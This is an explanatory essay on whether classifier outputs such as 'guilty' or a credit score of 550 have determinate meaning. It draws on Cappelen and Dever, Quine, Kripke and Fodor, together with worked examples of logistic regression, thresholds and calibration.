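# Do classifier outputs such as "guilty" or a credit score have a determinate meaning?

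## What is being asked when we ask what "guilty" or "550" means?

A classifier is a computer system that assigns an input to a category or gives it a score. Banks use classifiers to score loan applicants, doctors use them to sort photographs of moles, and judges use them to estimate how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. The word or number a classifier displays is its explicit output. People who read "malignant" or "550" usually take it as information about a tumour or a borrower, and they act on it. Whether such an output has a definite meaning, and what could give it one, are questions for the philosophy of language, though much of the relevant evidence comes from computer science, law and medicine.

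The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) raise the question through an invented case in *Making AI Intelligible*. Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage. She provides her financial history and the passwords to her social media accounts, and within minutes she learns that the bank has declined her because her credit score is 550, which counts as very poor. An AI system called SmartCredit computed the score, another part of the system turned the score into a refusal, and no human took a direct part in the decision.

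Lucie first asks what the output 550 means, and the bank answers that it is a credit score representing how creditworthy she is. She then asks what *makes* it mean that. The bank shows her a diagram of SmartCredit's network, which has ten layers of 128 artificial neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections. It also lets her watch the calculation on her own case, from a list of about 100,000 integers to 550. Finally, Lucie points to a number in the middle of the calculation, 13,483, and asks how the final score results from other meaningful considerations. The bank cannot tell her whether the score came from her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

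An answer to one of these questions may leave the others open. The bank could be right that 550 stands for creditworthiness without knowing why, just as most English speakers know what "Paris" names but could not give a theory of names. Cappelen and Dever ask whether Lucie's question is sensible and what kind of fact could answer it, rather than what any particular score means. They ask the same about legal software that displays "guilty". Does the output really mean that the defendant is guilty, and is guilt what the software tracks?

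### How a classifier arrives at a word

The mechanism is simpler than it looks in the bank's diagram. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain it in *Speech and Language Processing* using logistic regression, a basic kind of classifier. They describe a neural network as a series of such classifiers stacked on one another. Their example sorts film reviews into positive and negative.

The system first turns the review into numbers, called features. A sample review becomes six of them: 3 favourable words, 2 unfavourable ones, a 1 because the word "no" occurs, 3 pronouns of the first or second person, a 0 because there is no exclamation mark, and 4.19, the natural logarithm of the review's length. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias. With the weights in the example the sum is

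z = (2.5 × 3) − (5.0 × 2) − (1.2 × 1) + (0.5 × 3) + (2.0 × 0) + (0.7 × 4.19) + 0.1 = 0.833

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.70, which the designers read as a 70% probability that the review is positive.

The weights come from training. People collect examples and give each one a training label, which is the answer they regard as correct: 1 for a positive review, 0 for a negative one. A loss function measures how far the classifier's score is from the label. The usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the labelled class, so a score of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.36 if the label is "positive" and 1.2 if it is "negative". An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

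Jurafsky and Martin set up a single step of this kind. The system uses only two features, the counts of favourable and unfavourable words, which are 3 and 2 for this review. All its weights start at zero, so its score is 0.5, while the label is 1. With a learning rate (which scales the size of the step) of 0.1, the weights move to 0.15 and 0.10 and the bias to 0.05, and the score for the same review rises to about 0.67. The count of *unfavourable* words now has a positive weight because this favourable review contained two of them, and other examples will have to reverse that. The arithmetic uses the features and the labels but not what the labels stand for, so training would run in exactly the same way if the same column of ones and zeros recorded something else. SmartCredit is a much larger system whose scores run from 1 to 1,000, and its labels are scores that human credit assessors gave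 to past applicants.

Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a word. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from an online course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores two emails at 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5 the filter classifies both as spam, and with a threshold of 0.95 it classifies only the first as spam. Suppose a court's program works the same way and gives a defendant a score of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, the program outputs "guilty". If the supplier raises the threshold to 0.9, it outputs "not guilty", even though the evidence, the weights and the score haven't changed.

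The choice of threshold depends on what users want to avoid. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, divides classification into a statistical problem, predicting probabilities, and a decision problem, acting on them. Predicting the chance of rain tomorrow, for example, is separate from deciding whether to take an umbrella. Doctors who screen for tumours may want a positive label at scores far below 0.5, since a missed cancer does more harm than a further test. An insurance example in the manual uses a threshold of around 0.02. With a threshold that low, patients with scores of 0.03 and 0.97 would get the same label.

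Jurafsky and Martin write the possible outputs of their classifier either as "positive" and "negative" or as 1 and 0, and the calculation is the same either way. A programmer adds a line of code that displays the word "guilty" after the calculation, when the result is 1. When a user prompts a language model to label a text, however, the model produces the label by predicting the next word from its whole vocabulary.

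### Content, tracking and error

Suppose a program outputs "guilty" and the defendant is innocent. Most people would say the program got it wrong, which assumes that its output had content. An output's content is what it represents as being so, and this content makes the output true or false. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the idea by comparing one of Alan Turing's socks with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The sock cannot be false, because it does not represent anything. If Lucie's credit score of 550 has the content that she is a poor credit risk, it is true if she is one and false otherwise. If the score has no content, it may still be useless, harmful or the product of a bug, but it is not false.

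Metasemantics is the theory of what makes a sign mean what it does. "The number 550 means that Lucie is a poor risk" is a claim about content. "It means that because of the cases the designers trained the system on" is a metasemantic claim. Lucie wanted a claim of this kind when the bank showed her its diagram.

Tracking is a weaker relation than representing. An output tracks a property when it varies reliably with that property, as a person's heart rate varies with excitement. Cappelen and Dever observe that relying on AI presupposes that it can track creditworthiness, recidivism or cancer. But Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that correlations alone do not determine what something represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one varies with edges in the image, with boundaries between objects and with elements of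 texture, and the correlations don't establish which of these the cell represents. Correlation also cannot explain how something could misrepresent. Someone wearing glasses with image-flipping prisms will reach left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's.

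The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes two senses of "mean". In the first, twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived for twelve years, and smoke means fire. Meaning in this sense cannot be false: if there was no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. In the second, the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether or not Colleen is ill. Thoughts have meaning in this second sense. When someone sees a fox in poor light and thinks "dog", the thought is mistaken only because it means *dog*. If it meant *dog or fox*, it would be true. So something other than the cause of the thought on that occasion has to fix its content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies this requirement to machine learning. A content is determinate when there is a fact about which of the rival candidate properties the output represents.

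An output misrepresents, then, when it has a content and that content is false. The notion of misrepresentation can also be useful in explanations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes an imagined network that misrepresents two inputs as the same, and suggests that this may help explain why the network outputs the wrong label.

Engineers count errors with a confusion matrix, a table that compares predictions with the truth. A legitimate email in the spam folder, for example, is a false positive. The score, as Google puts it, "is not reality, or ground truth", so somebody must decide what the column for actual positives records. This is easy enough for spam, but for "guilty" the column could record either whether the defendant committed the act or whether a jury convicted. If a classifier outputs "guilty" for an innocent defendant whom a jury convicted,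 that output is a false positive under the first definition and a true positive under the second. Engineers therefore have to decide what "guilty" means before they can count errors, so the count can't be used to determine the meaning.

In practice, the label column holds whatever is on record. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that designers train a system on in place of the property they care about, such as an arrest in place of an offence. If the system's output represents offending, it could match every arrest label and still misrepresent who offended.

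Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. According to scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, about 80% of the cases that a well-calibrated system scores near 0.8 belong to the positive class. Calibration is a property of groups, so if a system gives 0.2 to each of 100 borrowers and 20 of them default, its scores for that group are calibrated, and no single default shows that a 0.2 was false. But if "guilty" means that the defendant is guilty, it is false whenever the defendant is innocent. Calibration also depends on which outcome is chosen, since a score may closely match the frequency of arrests but not the frequency of offences.

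### The word, the state and the act

Someone who asks what "guilty" means on a court's screen may be asking about the English word, the system state that led to its display, or what the court does by issuing it.

The word "guilty" had a meaning in English before any program printed it. Philosophers of language commonly hold that the conventions of a community fix such meanings. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts this but argues that the outputs of language models express no propositions, so a model that produces "and" does not express the concept of conjunction. One can reject this argument and still distinguish what a sentence means from what its producer says with it. Cappelen and Dever remark that if a monkey at a keyboard happens to type a line of *Hamlet*, the sentence means something, but it would be odd to credit the monkey with having said it.

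The output state is the value in the machine, such as 0.70 or 1, before any word appears. Designers of a diagnostic system *want* this state to represent malignancy, and designers of a credit system want it to represent risk. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, stress that a system does not mean that Lucie is high risk just because it prints "Lucie is high risk". Showing that it does would take a controversial metasemantic argument. The state might have some other content that happens to be expressed in English words, or, as a sceptic would insist, no content beyond what the people around the machine mean.

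The institution's act, by contrast, is not true or false, though people can challenge it as unlawful or unfair and appeal against it. When a court pronounces a defendant guilty, the conviction takes effect even if the person did nothing. Similarly, the bank has refused Lucie's application whether or not she would have repaid the loan. Whether the bank acted properly is also a separate question from whether the score is accurate. The bank might correctly follow its own rules using a score that misrepresents Lucie, or it might have an accurate score but refuse her unreasonably because it has set its threshold too high.

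### Ignorance, indeterminacy and vagueness

Lucie does not know what gives 550 the meaning the bank takes it to have, and the bank may not either. There may still be a fact about what the number represents that nobody has discovered, perhaps because it depends on training records the bank did not keep.

Indeterminacy is different because there is no such fact to find. The best-known thesis of this kind is W. V. O. Quine's, about translation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine argued that a sentence always has alternative translations and that nothing objective in the world decides between them, so there is no fact of the matter about which is correct. This is a stronger claim than that the evidence cannot settle the question, since two theories about the interior of a distant planet may fit every measurement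 anyone could make, and one of them may still be true. To establish that a classifier's output is indeterminate between two properties, one has to argue that nothing about the system, its history or its use makes it represent one of them in particular, not just that nobody can tell which one it represents.

Vague words have borderline cases. For example, whether a man of 180 cm is tall has no absolute answer, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*. "High risk" and "creditworthy" are vague in the same way. Some borderline questions seem to resist every method of inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of whether a two-headed man has been decapitated if someone cuts off one of his heads. Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. Epistemicism, which the handbook chapter *Vagueness* discusses, holds that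 vague words have sharp boundaries and that vagueness is only our ignorance of where they lie.

The encyclopedia of cognitive science plots "tall" both as a step at a fixed height and as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve similar in shape to the one that turns a classifier's sum into a score. The resemblance can mislead because middle values on the two curves can have different causes. A man whose height is known exactly may fall in the middle of the curve for "tall" because speakers hesitate to call him tall, whereas a defendant who definitely did or did not commit the crime may score 0.5 for guilt because his recorded features do not reveal which.

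A threshold removes any vagueness about when "high risk" appears on the screen, but it does not settle what the phrase represents there. It might represent an arrest within two years or a conviction within two years. Both are fairly precise, so if nothing settled which one the output represented, the output would be indeterminate without being vague. "Tall", by contrast, is vague but clearly about height.

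## Does the output mean anything, or do only the people around it?

Asking which property "guilty" or "550" represents presupposes that the output represents something. Cappelen and Dever base their book on the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. In the second chapter, an invented sceptic called Alfred argues the opposing case in a dialogue with a philosopher.

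### Alfred's case

People often say that a program "says" a mole is malignant. Alfred regards this as loose talk. He thinks a person does the saying, whether the doctor who reads the screen, the judge, or the programmer who chose the words. Ordinary speech gives him some support. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, observe that people also talk of what a test or a search "found", and they borrow the philosopher John Searle's description of such talk as metaphorical.

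If Alfred is right, Lucie's credit score of 550 means whatever the bank's staff mean by it, and a theory of human language will explain anything else about its meaning.

Cappelen and Dever answer with a counterexample. Suppose someone changes only the text displayed by a program that checks photographs of moles. Where it used to display a cancer warning, it now displays that the subject is guilty of second-degree murder. If the people who choose and read the words determine what the output means, the program now produces findings about murder. That seems absurd, because it still responds to skin exactly as it did before.

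Alfred has a partial answer. The sentence on the screen is about murder, because English speakers use it that way, and it is false of nearly everyone in the photographs. But he still has to explain why this change ruins the program when replacing "malignant" with its German translation would not. Both new labels depend on human choice, but the German word still fits the moles that the system picks out, so whether a label fits depends on something besides choice.

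The dialogue also describes a light that comes on when a system detects a stop sign. Someone could redefine the light as a signal for giraffes. People who accepted the new definition might even use it as a code, switching the light on by hand to tell each other that a giraffe was near. But the redefinition would not make the system any better at detecting giraffes, and a driver who saw the light should still brake.

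Comparisons with tools help Alfred more. A hammer can fail at its purpose, but it can't be false. If a classifier is a tool like a hammer, a wrong label is only a malfunction. A calculator is harder to place, because one that shows 5 for 2 + 2 has got the sum wrong. Stone and Stojnić report the usual explanation of how older text-generating software can produce meaningful text, which is that the meaning comes from the design. This explanation also suits calculators. Engineers decided which circuit state stands for which number and built the circuit to follow the rules of arithmetic, so their decisions fix both what a display means and when it appears. With a trained classifier, engineers decide only what word to display. Training determines which photographs produce "malignant", and often nobody can state the resulting rule. The comparison with a calculator therefore explains what the word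 on the screen means better than it explains what the classifier's internal state represents, if anything.

Alfred can also treat outputs as events that merely cause people to form beliefs. This makes the doctor's reaction hard to explain. A doctor who reads "malignant" comes to believe that the mole is malignant, but a colleague who knows no English does not. The word affects the first doctor because of what it means. If an output is merely a cause, there is also nothing in it to contradict, yet Lucie can deny that she is a poor risk. Alfred would have to reply that she is contradicting the bank rather than the output.

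### The output as evidence

A stronger form of scepticism treats outputs as reasons for belief but denies that they have content. Cappelen and Dever discuss it in chapter 8 as "No-Content-Just-Evidence". On this view the stop-sign light represents nothing. It is evidence from a reliable detector, much as the rings in a stump are evidence of a tree's age. The light is on and seldom comes on without a stop sign, so the driver concludes that there is probably a stop sign ahead, and only that conclusion is true or false.

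The strength of the evidence depends on the detector's accuracy and on how common stop signs are. Suppose the light comes on for 95% of scenes with a stop sign and 5% of scenes without one, and one scene in ten has a sign. Of 1,000 scenes, the light comes on for 95 of the 100 with a sign and 45 of the 900 without one. When the driver sees the light, the probability of a sign is therefore 95/140, or about 68%. On a road where half the scenes have a sign, it is 95%. These calculations are correct whether or not the light means "stop sign".

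The evidential view handles the cases that trouble Alfred well. Whatever the relabelled mole checker prints, its output is still evidence of cancer to anyone who knows its history, and not evidence of murder. The view also avoids the problem of determinacy, because one output can be evidence of many things at once. The light is evidence of both a stop sign and a working bulb, and there doesn't have to be a fact about which of them it represents. If the view is right, "guilty" on a court's screen may support several conclusions about a defendant without representing any of them.

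Cappelen and Dever reply that the sceptic assumes that the detector is reliable. Training shows only that the system responds to some structural property of the images, which they call S, and that S has matched the labels so far. S might be an arrangement of edges and colours that has no name. A detector of S detects stop signs only as long as the two occur together, and researchers can separate them in adversarial experiments by making small changes to an image. So the claim that the light reliably detects *stop signs* needs a separate argument.

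Developers' standard defence is held-out testing, which Cappelen and Dever do not discuss in their reply. Developers set aside some of the labelled examples, train the system on the rest, and count its errors on the examples they set aside. If the true error rate is p, the chance that the system gets all of n independent examples right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is greater than roughly 3/n. A perfect result on 1,000 held-out photographs is therefore good evidence that the system errs on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 photographs of that kind. Developers can draw this conclusion without knowing what S is.

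The conclusion holds only for photographs like those in the test. A system that does well on clear roads may fail when snow covers the signs. The test also measures errors against labels. If those labels are past convictions, a perfect result shows only that S also goes with convictions in new cases. Held-out testing answers the objection fairly well for stop signs in familiar conditions, but leaves much of it unanswered for "guilty".

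A theory of content has the same difficulty. Suppose the theory establishes that the light means there is a stop sign. The light is then false whenever S occurs without a sign, but the theory does not tell the driver how often that happens, which the driver needs to know. A defender of the theory also has to explain why the light means *stop sign* and not *S*, given that the training examples fit both. The argument from S is therefore a problem for both sides and is not a reason to prefer content to evidence.

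Content would add a standard of correctness that stays the same whoever reads the output. If S turns on the light where there is no sign, the evidential view counts the light as misleading evidence for the driver but good evidence for an engineer studying S. Someone who thinks the light was simply wrong needs more than the evidential view provides.

### Words that nobody intends

The word "guilty" seems to have a meaning in a way that a light does not, even if the internal state that produced it has no content. But some philosophers think that a word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if someone intends that meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend this claim, add that language models lack the necessary intentions, and conclude that even a chatbot's fluent sentences are meaningless.

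In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases, a woman called Sita sees something stuck in a window. She thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, even though her hearers would naturally take "bat" to mean the sports equipment, which would make her sentence true. Her intention seems to have determined which sense of "bat" she used.

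They extend the point to words that are not ambiguous. The same sound or mark could belong to countless possible languages, so a speaker has to intend to use one set of conventions. This intention can be implicit. It is enough that a thought about the animal explains why Sita spoke. They find nothing comparable in a language model, whose training consists of predicting tokens, the short pieces into which software divides text. The model initially encodes "bat" the same way whichever sense the writer meant.

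Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that words need them to have meaning. Someone who means to talk about cats might slip and say, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The sentence is false, and it would lose the speaker a point in a trivia contest, even though the speaker never intended to say "rats". In another of their examples, a doctor means to text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to their child but accidentally sends it to a nurse. A nurse who then tests a patient can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

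Stone and Stojnić hold that a sound or mark counts as a particular word because of the process that selects it from the speaker's mental store of words. A causal history links the stored item to the word's first use, and the word carries its conventional meaning with it. The result for Sita is the same as on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's theory, since she selected the word for the animal. Stone and Stojnić also cite evidence that language models separate the senses of an ambiguous word as they process its context, which weakens the point about how a model encodes "bat".

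Slips of the tongue do not completely refute the intentional theory. They show that a speaker can use a word without intending to use it, but the person who says "rats" still intends to speak English and to tell someone something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could hold that meaning requires at least these intentions.

Much of this dispute doesn't apply to a classifier with fixed labels. The classifier has even less claim to intentions than a language model, but a programmer with ordinary intentions typed the word "guilty" into its software. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because Carson's intentions gave the original its meaning and the copier preserves the text. Software that displays a stored word preserves it at least as well. So even if their argument shows that chatbot output is meaningless, the label keeps its English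 meaning.

This case differs from a photocopy because Carson wrote whole sentences, whereas the programmer had no particular defendant in mind, and the software pairs the word with a person later. Stone and Stojnić point to a similar puzzle about form letters from a bank, in which "you" refers to a customer the designers never met. The "you" on a roadside billboard reading "Jesus loves you" also refers to strangers. People easily understand such texts, so "guilty" can still have a meaning even though the programmer didn't know who the defendant would be.

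Green's argument in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* is harder to apply to classifiers. Green argues that words can have linguistic meaning even when their producer meant nothing by them, provided the producer performed a phatic act, an utterance made with some sensitivity to grammar. A person can perform one by saying "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", while knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. Dust that happens to settle in the shape of those letters contains no words. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words carry the usual meanings. A classifier that displays a stored label has no such sensitivity. It would display "guilty" or a picture of a gavel in the same way, so any phatic act would be the programmer's.

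Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments does apply to classifiers, though it concerns the output state more than the word. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a language model would learn exactly the same weights from them. The same holds for a classifier and its labels, so the weights alone cannot make the value 1 mean that a defendant is guilty. Externalists agree, and they look for content in the system's history and surroundings. The argument is a reason to doubt that the content is inside the machine, but it does not show that the state has no content.

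Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain how people could learn from meaningless outputs. Readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the text, which gives it what the two philosophers call ersatz meaning. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to resemble the sentence about the bat, Sita may read it as a sentence, though she will agree when pressed that the trail means nothing. When a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers choose the sense of "bat" that makes the answer relevant and likely to be informative.

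This is a better theory for Alfred than causal prods because it explains why the doctor who reads "malignant" forms a belief about malignancy. The doctor treats the output as if a competent colleague had examined the mole and written the word. But the pretence is useful only if the system is reliable, so Alfred would still need the kind of testing that the evidential view depends on.

Alfred can therefore explain what the relabelled mole checker's sentence means through the people who use English. A theory of words does not settle whether the state that triggers the sentence also represents something. Stone and Stojnić set aside whether a chatbot means anything *by* its sentences.

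### What assertion adds to content

Someone can utter a meaningful sentence without asserting it. An actor who delivers Hamlet's line about having known Yorick does not claim to have known anyone of that name. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, use this case to separate uttering a meaningful sentence from performing a speech act, such as asserting, warning or promising. Someone who asserts a claim commits to its truth. Other people can then accuse the speaker of error if the claim is false, and of wrongdoing if it is unjustified or a lie.

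Green and Michel also describe signalling, which is weaker than assertion. A signal is a trait or behaviour designed to convey information, and the design can come from natural selection. The bright skin of an Amazonian tree frog signals that the frog is toxic. If a mutant is born with the colours but without the poison, its skin signals something false. A machine signals with language when its makers designed it to convey the information that its sentences encode.

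Signalling offers a reply to No-Content-Just-Evidence. Tree rings are not designed to convey information, so they can mislead someone but cannot be false. Suppliers do design classifiers to convey information, so a wrong label can be false as well as misleading. But it can still be unclear what information a classifier is designed to convey. For example, a supplier might intend its software to convey who is guilty but train it to reproduce past convictions.

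Green and Michel imagine a network of speed cameras, Traffic I, that sends a driver a letter stating that the car was travelling at 100 km/h where the limit is 80 and demanding a fine of 50 euros. They think Traffic I signals but doubt that it asserts anything, because it lacks the mental representations it would need to act on its own objectives. They contrast it with RobotCop, a police robot that patrols a motorway, asks drivers about their circumstances and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They argue that the best explanation of RobotCop's behaviour would attribute beliefs and objectives to it, and that it could therefore make assertions on behalf of the police department.

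RobotCop would then be a proxy, which is someone or something that speaks for another party, the principal. Human officials routinely act as proxies. Green and Michel describe a letter from Missouri's revenue department to a taxpayer who owed $1,432 and paid $1,234, leaving $198 unpaid. The official who writes the letter speaks for the state, and doesn't need the elaborate intentions that philosophers usually require for assertion, as long as the letter stays within the state's own commitments.

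Their formal argument is hard to reconcile with their verdict that Traffic I performs no speech acts. They cite Traffic I to support the premise that some machines signal as proxies within their principals' commitments. Another premise is that a machine that signals in this way performs a speech act. Together, these premises imply that Traffic I performs speech acts. They could avoid this only by restricting the second premise to machines that have objectives, as RobotCop does.

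A classifier that displays one of two labels is much more like Traffic I than RobotCop, so it asserts nothing if asserting requires having objectives. The institution that uses it may still acquire a commitment, as Green and Michel's discussion of *conditional* speech acts helps to explain. A government that taxes income at 6% is committed to demanding $3,000 from a person who earns $50,000, even before an official writes to them. Similarly, if a bank announces that anyone with a score of 550 is a very poor risk, and SmartCredit gives Lucie that score, the bank is committed to the claim that she is a very poor risk, even if no employee has ever thought so.

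The commitment can change while the output stays the same. Before a court adopts a program, for example, the supplier might try it on 1,000 closed cases, compare the printouts with the records and count the mismatches. If the program prints "guilty" for 400 of the cases, nobody has accused those 400 people of anything by running the test. If a prosecutor later presents an identical printout to a judge as proof that a defendant committed the crime, the prosecutor asserts that the defendant is guilty and has to answer for that claim.

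Answering for a claim usually means giving reasons when someone challenges it and withdrawing it if those reasons prove bad. Lucie's bank can withdraw its claim about her, but it cannot give the reasons behind the score because it does not know them. It can offer at most the system's record with other applicants. People and institutions do the asserting, as Alfred rightly says, but they often rely on the system for what they assert. A judge who repeats "high risk" without knowing whether it refers to arrest or conviction has to answer for a claim that the judge could not state precisely.

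## Why might there be no fact about which property an output represents?

If a judge asks a software supplier whether "high risk" refers to arrest or to conviction, the supplier can give a right answer only if the output represents one rather than the other. Three philosophical arguments give reasons to doubt that there is always a fact about which property an output represents. W. V. O. Quine's argument is about translation, Saul Kripke's is about following a rule, and Jerry Fodor's is about the causes of thoughts.

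### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist who has to learn an unknown language without an interpreter. A speaker says "Gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The linguist guesses that this means "Rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in many situations and noting when speakers agree and disagree. Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt agreement, together with those that would prompt disagreement. Suppose "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning.

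The word "gavagai" might still refer to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to attached rabbit parts, rather than to rabbits. Wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit stages and rabbit parts, so speakers would accept or reject the word in exactly the same situations whichever it referred to. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part of one.

The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same". The same answers suggest that gavagais are rabbits if a local phrase means "are the same", and that they are stages of rabbits if it means "are stages of the same animal". Quine argues that a translator can always adjust the rest of the dictionary to keep either choice, and that both dictionaries will fit everything the speakers say or are disposed to say.

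Quine's argument has two premises. The first is that the only facts about a word's meaning are facts about how speakers are disposed to use it. The second is that rival translations fit those dispositions equally well. He concludes that there is no fact about which translation captures what the word refers to. A critic can reject the first premise and look for further facts about meaning, for example in speakers' brains. The second premise is hard to check because Quine gives no complete pair of rival dictionaries and admits that making a pair would double the translator's work.

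*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) applies the argument to a computer vision system whose label "wolf" turns out to refer to snow. The comparison is loose, because an engineer can show the system a wolf on grass, but no one can show a speaker a rabbit without rabbit parts. Quine also thinks that the linguist can translate "Gavagai" as a whole sentence reporting that a rabbit is there. A classifier's label is more like this one-word sentence than like a noun, since the system has no plural and no word for "the same". Quine's argument leaves open whether "wolf" refers to wolves or to stages of wolves, but the label is correct for the same photographs either way.

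### Plus and quus

In 1982 Kripke published an argument that he had found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

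Every sum you have ever done fits both addition and quus, a function that gives the same answers as addition for those sums but different answers for some others. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what made your word "plus" stand for addition rather than quus.

Kripke's sceptic lets you appeal to more facts than Quine does. You may cite anything about your mind or behaviour, and the sceptic grants that you remember all of it perfectly. The challenge is therefore about whether there is a fact about what you meant, not how you could know it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* emphasises. If you answer that you learned a general instruction for adding, the sceptic asks what gave the words of that instruction their meaning, which raises the same problem.

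An adequate answer must identify a fact that picks out addition rather than quus and explain why that fact makes 125 the answer you *should* give. Kripke considers candidates such as mental images, special experiences and dispositions to answer, and argues that they all fail. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by any word. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", but he tries to accommodate the argument rather than find a fact that would refute it.

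According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the philosopher Paul Boghossian observed that the sceptic's argument relies only on general features of content, so it would apply to anything that has content. This limits its use against classifiers in particular, because if it shows that a program's "guilty" has no determinate content, it shows the same about a jury's. Anyone who thinks that juries mean something definite must believe that the sceptic has made a mistake, and can then ask whether correcting it would also allow the program's output to have a determinate meaning.

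### Dogs, foxes and flies

Some theories hold that a state represents whatever causes it. On such a theory, someone who sees a fox in poor light and thinks "dog" is not mistaken, because foxes are among the causes of the thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a blow to the head as another possible cause, which the thought would then also represent. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or".

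A similar difficulty arises even when a dog *is* the cause. *The Concept of Representation in ML* points out that the dog affects the brain through reflected light and an image on the retina, so causation alone does not explain why the thought is about the dog rather than the light. Fodor accepts that thoughts have contents, but he argues that causal theories need a principled way to distinguish the causes that fix a thought's content from those that merely trigger the thought.

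The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies and other black dots. Evolution can be used to support two accounts of what the frog's visual state represents. On the first, it represents flies, since frogs inherited the mechanism because it helped their ancestors catch flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes a rival account, on which evolution selected the mechanism for locating black dots, and this fed the frogs because flies look like black dots. If an experimenter moves a dot past the frog, the frog misrepresents it on the first account but represents it correctly on the second, even though it gets no food.

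### Two rules for the same loans

Suppose a bank trains a network on the records of 10,000 past loans, of which 400 ended in default. The bank intends an output of 1 to mean "will default". A rival interpretation is "will default or is under 21". None of the borrowers in the records were under 21, so both interpretations assign 1 to the same 400 borrowers and 0 to the other 9,600.

The bank then starts lending to younger people. Of its next 5,000 applicants, 100 (2%) are under 21 and will repay their loans. "Will default or belongs to group G" is true of these 100 people, but "will default" is not. The rules give the same result for everyone else.

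The example depends on the change in lending policy. If the bank had drawn its 10,000 cases at random from a population in which the rules gave different results for about 2% of people, the probability of including none of those people would be 0.98^10,000, which is less than 1 in 10^87. Large random samples therefore eliminate many of the rival rules a sceptic might propose. They don't eliminate rules that differ only for people missing from the records, and a bank has no repayment record for anyone it refused.

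Past outputs fit both rules equally well. If the network matched all 10,000 labels, its accuracy, loss and confusion matrix are the same whichever rule the bank uses to evaluate it. Held-out cases from the same records don't distinguish the rules either, because nobody in them is under 21.

In a simple network, training may not even affect how the system treats young applicants. Each step of training a logistic regression changes each weight in proportion to the value of the feature it multiplies. A feature that records whether someone is under 21 has the value 0 in every training case, so the labels have no effect on its weight, which stays where it started unless the designers add something else that changes it. If the weight started at 0, a young applicant gets the same score as an older one with the same finances. If it started at a large positive number, the network outputs 1 for nearly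 everyone under 21.

### Why a fixed response is not a standard

Once training ends, the weights determine the network's output for every possible applicant, including the 100 on whom the rules disagree. It may seem that the bank can find out which rule the network follows just by entering their details.

Suppose the network outputs 1 for all 100. It has made 100 mistakes if 1 means "will default", and none if 1 means "will default or belongs to group G". If it had output 0 for all of them, it would have made no mistakes on the first reading and 100 on the second. The bank has learned how the network treats young applicants, which it needs to know, but either meaning fits the result if the bank counts some outputs as errors.

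Dispositionalism is the view that a speaker's dispositions to respond fix what the speaker means. One of the three objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out is that human dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so large that a person would die before taking them in. The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on a distant star even though nobody can get it there, so a person's dispositions might also extend beyond what the person can do. Boghossian answered that the glass could stay the same on the star, whereas a person would need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers.

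This objection does not apply to many classifiers. A network that takes a fixed list of numbers, each stored with a fixed number of digits, has a finite set of possible inputs and gives an output for each. So the sceptic cannot invent a rule that differs only on inputs the network cannot take.

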